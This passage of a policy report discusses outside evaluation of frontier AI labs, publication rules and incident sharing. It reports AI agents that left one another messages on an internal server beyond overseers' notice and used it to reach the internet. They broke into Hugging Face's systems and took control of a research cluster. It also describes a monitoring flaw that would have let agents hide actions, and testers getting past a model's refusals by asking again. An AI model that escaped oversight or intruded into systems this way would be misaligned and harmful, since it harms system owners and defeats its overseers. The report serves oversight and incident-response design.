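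The administration withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters covered in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would again test the newest models. In *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg asked him how long this would last. He was confident about the latest generation but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume the arrangement would be permanent.

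A coordinating body therefore needs more than a developer's consent, because the developer's government can override that consent. A contract with a company would not have preserved the UK institute's access if the White House had insisted on ending it. Written agreements with both the developer and its government would help, particularly if they required notice before either withdrew.

### Evaluators inside the company

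In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

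OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. Finding several new vulnerabilities in three weeks is good evidence that embedded evaluators are useful. OpenAI said that it had patched the ones affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The UK institute was in much the same position with GPT-5.5.

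In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The lack of access to the architecture could matter if a new one let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

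Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. A company can reasonably put an unfamiliar evaluator in a probationary tier, but a review that the company must approve before publication should not count as independent.

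OpenAI signed agreements for its own pilot on 16 November, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research placed a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal states of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

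The table compares the main arrangements. No law requires any of them, so a company can decline to renew.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Right to publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests before release | British government, with each developer's consent | Unreleased models | Yes, but must respect confidentiality | The developer; the US government also interrupted it |
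| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose | Finished after three weeks |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain | Runs for four months; OpenAI can decline to extend it |

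Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. According to thezvi, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the question that most requires an evaluator inside the company.

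Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the pilot as a retreat. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

The pilot still has some good terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. The pilot is useful as a first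 stage, but OpenAI should stop treating it as equivalent to what Altman promised.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's reasons for caution are reasonable up to a point. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about its models could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Theft is the more serious concern, because someone who steals a model's parameters can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Every additional person with access gives a thief another target. In their summer trial, METR and Redwood worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

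These are sensible precautions for protecting data, but escorts can discourage employees from speaking openly. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams at work. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A coordinating body could let companies closely monitor every file its evaluators open and still insist on interviewing employees with nobody else from the company present.

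The companies also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and no coordinating body could run the same tests at every laboratory. The body could instead assign separate teams to competing developers and let them share test protocols but not notes. However, a trade secret may be evidence of risk. If a new training method makes a model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to read, a report that keeps the method secret may have to leave out the reason for concern.

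Delay is also a drawback, because a 30-day test at the end of development could erase much of a company's lead. Embedded evaluators can start while the model is still in training, so a developer that wants to launch quickly has a reason to give them early access.

### Protecting evaluators from the companies they test

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result. That rule prevents OpenAI from buying a favorable result, but testers may still hope for another contract. If an evaluator earns $1 million a year from each of five developers, a harsh report that loses one client costs it a fifth of that income. If the developers instead pay fixed amounts into a pool and someone else divides the money, the same report should cost the evaluator nothing. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment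 models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Pooling fees would help METR less, which is funded mainly by donations but still needs each developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A third party should therefore assign evaluators as well as pay them, and a developer should be able to reject one only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. An assigned evaluator may know the developer's systems less well than one the developer would have chosen. Assignments of two or three years would give it time to learn them, though they may also make it friendlier to the developer.

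Control over publication is the most direct threat to evaluators' independence. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing their research. They also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers could not have disclosed these rules if OpenAI had not published them. One excerpt exempts results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available. The restriction is therefore tightest before release, when a warning would be most useful, and on versions that the public never receives.

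METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still considered the arrangement an excellent step forward and thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

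A written right to publish would replace the informal understanding between evaluator and developer. The developer could have 14 days to request redactions on listed grounds, such as security or trade secrets, and the evaluator would mark every redaction in the report. Anthropic's terms for METR are already close to this. The coordinating body should put such terms in a standard contract, because an evaluator that negotiates alone can lose the work to another that accepts weaker publication rights.

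Conflicts of interest also arise when people move between companies and evaluators. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, so he knows the industry he wants to audit. But an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may judge it leniently, and one who has just left may be judging former colleagues' work, or their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. In a field this small, a two-year wait for everyone would exclude too many competent people. Six months might be enough for junior staff, while people who have run safety programmes or hold shares should wait longer.

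Whole organisations can have the same conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator's owners could make far more from a sale that size than from any testing contract. The standard terms should therefore bar a developer from buying an evaluator for some years after an assessment.

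### When the law requires outside verification

The Frontier Act would replace some of this goodwill with a legal duty. It would require all the larger developers to undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance, and the very largest to retain a licensed verification organisation as well. These developers could no longer refuse outside scrutiny altogether. A licence can show that a verifier is competent, but the verifier would still have a reason to please the developer that hires and pays it.

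California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a reward instead. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This could attract companies that would fight a compulsory audit, but it could also lead them to seek the most lenient certifier, since every certificate would bring the same protection. The two approaches may not be able to coexist. According to Transformer, the Frontier Act would block state laws on outside auditing and independent verification, and several analysts have noticed that it would do so before the federal system was in place.

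ARI does not think a healthy market for independent verification exists yet, so its plan starts with government examiners. Some would test models, while a standing team would inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. In the second phase, each developer would also choose one accredited verifier for each area of risk. In the third, each developer would have two verifiers per area, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. The government would still do some of the examinations itself.

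Using two verifiers would reveal leniency that the regulator could miss with only one report. If the chosen verifiers passed developers in 18 of 20 examinations and the assigned verifiers in only 12 of the same 20, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the chosen verifiers' work. However, every examination would need two qualified teams, and such teams are already scarce.

Someone also has to decide which evaluators are qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the accredited firms and could withdraw their accreditation, subject to government-approved standards. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. ARI proposes instead that the government accredit verifiers directly, one area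 of risk at a time.

Accrediting by area suits the present shortage, because a group that knows virology well could start work without proving that it understands cyberattacks. Provisional licences would let more groups start, provided an experienced examiner repeated part of their work. If the accreditor demanded full expertise in every area from the beginning, it might find almost no groups that qualified.

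## What to publish, what to share with conditions and what to withhold

An evaluator with the right to publish still has to decide what to release. "Open research" can mean open papers, methods, code, data, test items, model weights or participation, and a coordinating body can offer one of these without the others. They differ most in how thoroughly they let an outsider check a result.

### What outsiders can check

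*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that its model refuses 94 per cent of harmful requests. If the developer publishes only a free paper, other researchers can read the argument but have to trust the number. A full account of the method, including how the developer chose the requests and what it counted as a refusal, lets them criticise the design and build a similar test. The code lets them look for bugs. With the data, in this case the model's answers, they can redo the marking, and might find that the software counted any answer beginning with an apology as a refusal, even when the model went on to help.

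To reproduce the 94 per cent result, outsiders need the test items, which here are the harmful requests. They also need the same model, which the developer may have changed or retired by then. With open weights, they can run an identical copy years later, study its internal states and retrain it. Participation means helping to choose the questions or write the code. It doesn't by itself let outsiders check a result, although they may catch a mistake before the test runs.

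Developers often release weights without the training data, so outsiders still can't tell whether the model was trained on the test questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard with an average score of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because developers have the most reason to keep tests for the worst dangers secret.

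Releasing more material would not be enough, because somebody also has to check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie assessed the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Researchers usually get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, so a coordinating body should pay for replications as well as publish the materials for them.

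### Reasons to withhold

Published test items can end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Other material helps attackers, who could, for example, follow a full record of how a tester got a model to break into a network. Some of what evaluators see belongs to a company that shared it only because they promised to keep it secret.

These reasons for withholding information stop applying at different times. The body can usually publish test items once it has retired them. A flaw in a program becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A trade secret may keep its value until a rival works it out, and instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. If the body gives only "safety reasons" for withholding all of this, it will not know when to release any of it.

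A company that wants to suppress an embarrassing result is more likely to call it commercially sensitive than to admit the real reason, so someone other than the company has to judge the claim.

### Publication duties at CERN and elsewhere

Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN's founding treaty, the results of its work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The same article bars CERN from military work. CERN now requires its authors to publish all original research open access, and a central fund covers the cost. Because the duty to publish is in the treaty, a director who finds a result inconvenient can't drop it as they could an office policy.

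The duty applies to scientific results, but CERN handles much of its technology differently. *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that CERN cannot prevent military use of a technology it has published, but can forbid that use in a contract. A safety body could share sensitive tools under similar contracts. However, a contract binds only the people who sign it, and the body would have to detect any breach. Contracts therefore suit a university laboratory with a reputation to lose better than an anonymous applicant.

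Other scientific bodies allow delays. The European Space Agency must publish its results after the scientists responsible for an experiment have used them, according to the copy of its convention held by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. ITER's *Information and Intellectual Property* lets the international fusion project wait a "reasonable period of time" so that its members can protect inventions. Neither rule sets a deadline, and a company could argue for a long time about what is reasonable.

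The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has a tighter rule. According to *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022), a research partner that wants to publish must give the others at least 15 days' notice, unless they have agreed otherwise. The others then have 15 days to object, and must show that publication would significantly harm their legitimate interests. A coordinating body should copy this rule because it puts the burden of proof on the partner that wants secrecy.

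CERN's policy of open publication is only partly useful as a model for an AI safety body, because CERN has no commercial rivals and its results, such as the mass of a particle, can't be misused. An AI safety body would have to make exceptions to open publication far more often, so its procedure for exceptions needs more care than its promise to publish.

### A procedure for exceptions

A workable procedure could have six steps:

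1. Before a project starts, its staff add it to a public register with the date they expect results.
2. When the results are ready, staff prepare everything for publication and show the developer the draft. Anyone who wants to keep an item back has 14 days to ask, and must name one of three grounds: contamination of a test, help to attackers, or a company's confidential information. A specialist checks all cyber and biology material for danger even if nobody asks.
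3. A reviewer from outside the project, with no financial tie to the developer, decides within another 14 days. The reviewer writes down what harm publication would do, whether the information is already public, and why a smaller cut would not be enough.
4. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the body publishes. Material that the specialist marked as dangerous goes to the appeal panel instead.
5. The researchers or the developer can appeal within seven days to three people who took no part in the first decision.
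6. The body lists every exception in public, with the type of material, the ground and a date for reconsidering it.

The register guards against what *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, calls "file-drawer" risks. If the body runs six tests on a model and publishes only the five that the model passed, readers will get the wrong impression even if every report is accurate.

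The public list should also state how much the omissions matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside companies keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. A reader can ignore the removal of a server's name, but should know if the developer has removed the only evidence that its monitoring works.

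Listing an exception can itself reveal sensitive information. Attackers who read an entry such as "new method for getting past the safeguards of model X" would learn that a method exists and where to look. A less specific entry, such as "Cyber, help to attackers, reconsider in March", would reveal much less. In rare cases even that may be too much, and the appeal panel could let the body delay the entry for a fixed time.

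The most serious objection to publishing by default is that the body can't recall an attack it should have withheld, though it can always release a withheld paper later. The body therefore doesn't publish dangerous material automatically when a reviewer is late. It should still publish everything else by default, because a faulty test that nobody outside can examine may go on clearing dangerous models for years.

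Finding enough reviewers will be hard. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel of five to seven unaffiliated academics and government institute staff review papers whose evidence is too dangerous to publish. Members would not review papers by anyone they had worked with in the past five years. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. For material that is confidential but not dangerous, one suitable reviewer could be enough. A coordinating body should start with one reviewer and use the panel only for appeals.

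Under the same proposal, authors who withhold evidence must make weaker claims. Public evidence can fully support a claim, and evidence that only a confidential panel has seen can support a qualified one. If not even the panel can see the evidence, the authors may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Developers therefore have a good reason not to exaggerate how secret their evidence is.

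The rule suits reassurances better than warnings. The body might find that a model can help someone build a weapon but be unable to show the evidence safely to any outsider. If it then heavily weakened its warning, a government might ignore a real danger. The body should be free to warn on evidence it can't share, provided it says that it is withholding the evidence, but it should never clear a model on such evidence.

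While a test stays secret, the body can run the test file through a standard function that turns it into a short code, and publish the code. Changing even one character in the file would produce a different code, so when the body releases the test, outsiders can confirm that it has not swapped in easier questions. *Evaluation Cards* mentions such cryptographic commitments along with canaries, which are unique strings of text placed in test files. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove the file, and a model that can recite the string has probably trained on the file. Outsiders cannot use either method to judge whether the questions were good.

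### Dividing up a cyber evaluation

Suppose the body tests a newly released model on a simulated company network, and the model takes over the network in 4 of 10 attempts. The body could divide the evaluation as follows.

| Part | Decision | Reason | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score, 4 of 10, with its 95% interval of 17 to 69% | Publish | Gives an attacker no instructions | Whether the conclusion follows from the number |
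| Method: budget, number of attempts, marking rule | Publish | Describes the test without solving it | Whether the test was fair and long enough |
| Harness code | Publish, after removing any attack tools | General software for running tests, useful to every evaluator | Whether bugs affected the score |
| Test items: the simulated network and its flaws | Share under contract, and publish after retirement if safe | Developers could train on them | Whether the result repeats |
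| Transcripts of the attempts | Withhold, but let an outside reviewer read a random sample on the body's computers | A successful transcript is a worked solution | Whether the marking was right and whether the model cheated |

Withholding the transcripts is a smaller loss than it may seem, because a second team with the harness and the network can run the model again and produce its own. But if the second team's score differs greatly from the first, someone will have to compare both sets of transcripts, and the contract should allow for that.

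Publishing the headline score carries some risk, because criminals can use it to choose a model. But they could find that out fairly easily by trying a few models, while a hospital's security staff are unlikely to have the time. Publication therefore helps the defenders more. If the score is high enough to be alarming, the body should tell the developer and the authorities before publishing it.

AISI, the UK institute, already publishes a good deal at this level. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the average number of steps models completed on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. It also gave the range over ten runs, the token limit, the approximate size of the network and the cost of a run. These details let a reader judge the test fairly well without learning anything about how to carry out an attack.

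### Inspect

AISI has also shown that a government tester can give away its main software, Inspect. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a "solver" that gets the model to answer them and a "scorer" that marks the answers. One example in the software's documentation, *Inspect*, tests whether a model understands false beliefs. In one question, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. By changing the model's name, a researcher can run the same file on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on an open-weight model on their own computer. Inspect logs each run, so a colleague can see what happened.

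AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, including for profit. It chose an open-source release to build trust and encourage participation, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). More than 240 people have since contributed to the main program, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI reports that the evaluator Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. AISI picked these testimonials itself, but Apollo's decision to drop its own software is still fairly strong evidence that Inspect is useful.

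AISI has since published an engineering playbook on the less visible parts of testing, such as isolating untrusted code and tracking calls to model providers. New teams otherwise tend to build this infrastructure from scratch. A coordinating body could adopt Inspect and pay people to maintain it, which would be much cheaper than writing a rival.

If every evaluator uses the same scoring software and it contains a bug, they will all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The body should occasionally pay a team to check its most important results by repeating the test with different software.

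### Free models and computing for academics

A published test is little use to a researcher who can't afford to run it, but public programmes and companies offer help. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot gives researchers free computing, including for training jobs on hundreds of chips, and credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*.

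OpenAI's offer covers the most people. In July 2026 it promised 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each gets roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month account for a year, so the accounts would be worth about $240 million at list price. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the programme as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. Much of that commitment may therefore be OpenAI's own product, which costs it less than list price to provide.

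The programme is meant more for mathematicians and scientists who use AI than for people who study it. It doesn't include the weights or training data that many AI researchers ask for. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict weights to help prevent misuse, while researchers argue that the restrictions hamper independent evaluation and make results harder to reproduce. The restrictions may have both effects. Researchers usually can't find out why a model gives deceptive answers through a chat window, although a chemist can do excellent work that way.

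Even a free account may go unused. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares ten access programmes. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace, but her university required a review of even free AI tools. Eighteen days after she asked for approval, she had received only an automatic ticket. This is one person's experience, but it could easily happen at any university without a clear procedure. A coordinating body could write one approval file, covering data protection, security and liability, for many universities to reuse. It should also count how many researchers start work, since the number of awards is a poor measure of use.

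New York State has the opposite problem: it has plenty of computing power but little access to unreleased models. In 2026 it launched a testing centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. From January 2027, state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not to give the centre access to their unreleased models.

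### How far research on open-weight models carries over

Researchers who can't examine the internals of a closed model often study an open-weight one instead. How much they learn about the frontier depends partly on how far behind the open model is. AISI estimated in July that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

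The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

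These figures cover only cyber tasks and do not predict future gaps. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and open models may take longer to match them. British and American government testers later found that another open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

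Research time adds to the delay. If a team spends six months studying an open model that was 4 to 7 months behind at its release, its paper will describe abilities that closed models had 10 to 13 months earlier. This delay matters little for some research. A harness bug remains a bug whichever model the harness runs, and a method for detecting hidden goals may work on several generations of models. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, found training fixes on a small open model that also worked on larger ones.

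An open model's successes are better evidence about closed models than its failures. If an open model can take over a weakly defended network, the best closed models almost certainly can too, at least without their safeguards, but if it fails, researchers learn very little about the closed ones. Researchers also can't use an open model to test a company's filters, monitoring and account bans, because these are not part of the weights. Each year, the coordinating body could choose the most important open-model findings and ask developers to let its staff repeat those experiments on closed models.

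### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let people do research without anyone's permission. A doctoral student in Nairobi doesn't need a contract with a company in San Francisco, and the developer can't withdraw the model halfway through her thesis. Open weights can also make research much cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research.

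Open models are cheaper for criminals too, who can also strip out the safeguards and run the models without monitoring. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add filters, ban users or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can do any of those things. AISI sees the gap of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but that is not long for a hospital or a water company to replace old software.

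Much of the disagreement about releasing model weights is about marginal risk. A release adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model, but a great deal if the new model is the first open one that can, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. Decisions about release should therefore be made for each model, based on a measurement of the risk it adds. A coordinating body could make that measurement before release if the developer agreed to the test.

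The body would have to make the same decision about the small, deliberately flawed models it trains for research. It should normally publish the weights of a model that hides a goal, because other researchers need such models to test their detection methods and the model wouldn't help a criminal. It should withhold the weights of a model with extra training in virology. If its reviewers can't tell how much danger a model would add, they should wait three months and review it again, because the body can't take back weights once it has released them.

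## Sharing incident reports among competing companies

A coordinating body needs a faster channel for incidents than for research. Reviewers can take a month to decide what to cut from a research paper, but when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the people who run those servers need to know within hours. Other laboratories need a warning too, because they may be about to run a similar test with the same flaw. The body also has to persuade companies to use the channel, even though every report reveals a failure to their rivals.

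### From detection to publication

An *incident* is an event in which a frontier AI model causes harm, or gains access or takes action that nobody authorised. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't, because a safeguard worked or the developer was lucky. For example, an agent that enters someone else's server without permission has caused an incident even if it takes nothing. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment but a monitor stops it before it leaves, that is a near miss.

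A report could go through eight steps. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Detect.** The developer, the victim or an outside researcher notices something wrong.
2. **Classify.** Within 24 hours, the developer decides whether it is an incident or a near miss, and how serious it could be.
3. **Notify those exposed.** The developer tells anyone whose systems or data may be at risk, with enough detail for them to protect themselves.
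4. **Report to the body.** The developer sends a short first report within 72 hours of detection.
5. **Remove identifying detail.** The body's staff take out names and anything about commercial plans.
6. **Warn others.** The body tells other developers what to look for.
7. **Investigate.** The developer looks for the cause, and outsiders do the same after a serious incident.
8. **Publish.** The body releases an account once the people affected have fixed the flaws.

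The developer should classify an event by the worst outcome it can't yet rule out. If it waits for proof of harm, it will finish most of the investigation before it warns anybody.

A useful first report fits on a page. It gives the model's version and task, which safeguards were off, what the model did and when, and which outside systems it reached. It also includes traces that others can search for, such as network addresses, and states what the developer doesn't know yet. The developer can explain the cause in a second report. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that deadlines that assume the analysis is finished lead to premature and unreliable reports.

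The Forum also wants governments to limit compulsory reports to events above a clear threshold and to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. If companies had to report every anomaly, the serious cases would be hard to find. The proposal is sensible, though it comes from the companies that would have to report. But it lets a company keep quiet about a near miss that its rivals badly need to know about. A coordinating body could require its members to report one narrow kind of near miss, such as any case in which a model gets out of its test environment.

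Removing identifying detail works better in aviation, where thousands of pilots file reports, than it would among half a dozen AI developers, because anyone in the industry could guess which company had 1,000 agents in a hacking test. But a warning rarely needs to include the full details of an incident. For example, other laboratories could act on "Agents can use a package server to reach the internet, so check yours" while learning very little about who made the mistake.

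### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than those in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents then used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the server on 4 July, the people leading the response did not realise that agents were using it to communicate. They fixed the flaws they knew about, had the server rebuilt and let the tests resume.

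According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it that day, apparently to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI traced a security alert to its own agents. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

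A registry could have helped most between 13 and 20 July. If Hugging Face had sent it the attackers' network addresses and methods on 13 July, and the body had asked every developer to search its logs for them, OpenAI might have found its agents up to a week earlier. That could have been before 19 July, when the agents, which had turned back to OpenAI's own network, gained administrator control of a research cluster. But OpenAI would have had to search the logs of a test that it thought was isolated from the internet.

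A registry could have stopped the agents during their two days inside Hugging Face only if somebody had recognised the earlier warnings. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The failure to act in the six weeks between the first warning signs and the attack was also mostly internal, since a team that doesn't alert its own security managers is unlikely to alert a registry. A compulsory near-miss report might still have helped, because someone senior would have had to read and sign it.

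The outside reports came on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. A registry could have published a short interim account sooner, but it could not have sped up a proper investigation much. METR and Redwood Research produced 91 pages on how the agents worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their remit excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. After a serious incident, the coordinating body should choose the period that investigators examine, because the company involved may choose one that excludes its worst decisions.

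### The Medicare portal

The second case, which also involved OpenAI, concerns access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to learn of the access and the time that then passed before the government knew. If OpenAI learned of it on 1 August, these delays were 44 and 40 days. If it learned on 31 August, they were 74 and 10. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours would have shortened the second delay by between 7 and 37 days, but not the first, because a company can't report access it doesn't know about.

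A registry might have shortened the first delay indirectly. By 21 July, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside system. A body with the power to ask members to search past test logs could have done so that week. The time saved would have depended on how quickly OpenAI could search months of records.

| Delay | Length | Could a registry have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
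| First warnings at OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack | About six weeks | Only through a near-miss report |
| End of the attack to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days | Yes, with a confidential warning |
| Disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 4 days | Yes, if OpenAI had searched its logs |
| OpenAI's discovery to the outside reports | 37 days | Very little |
| Medicare access to OpenAI learning of it | 44 to 74 days | Perhaps, by prompting a search |
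| OpenAI learning of it to government notice | 10 to 40 days | Yes, with a deadline |

In both cases, the longest delays came before the developer understood what its agents had done. If a coordinating body built a registry without also pressing its members to monitor their tests, it would speed up sharing reports, which is the easier part, but not discovering incidents.

An early warning could have helped other companies too. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

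### Existing and proposed channels

The companies already have one channel for sharing safety information, a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons and the ability to act autonomously. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations, so they can't use a rival's weakness in a sales pitch.

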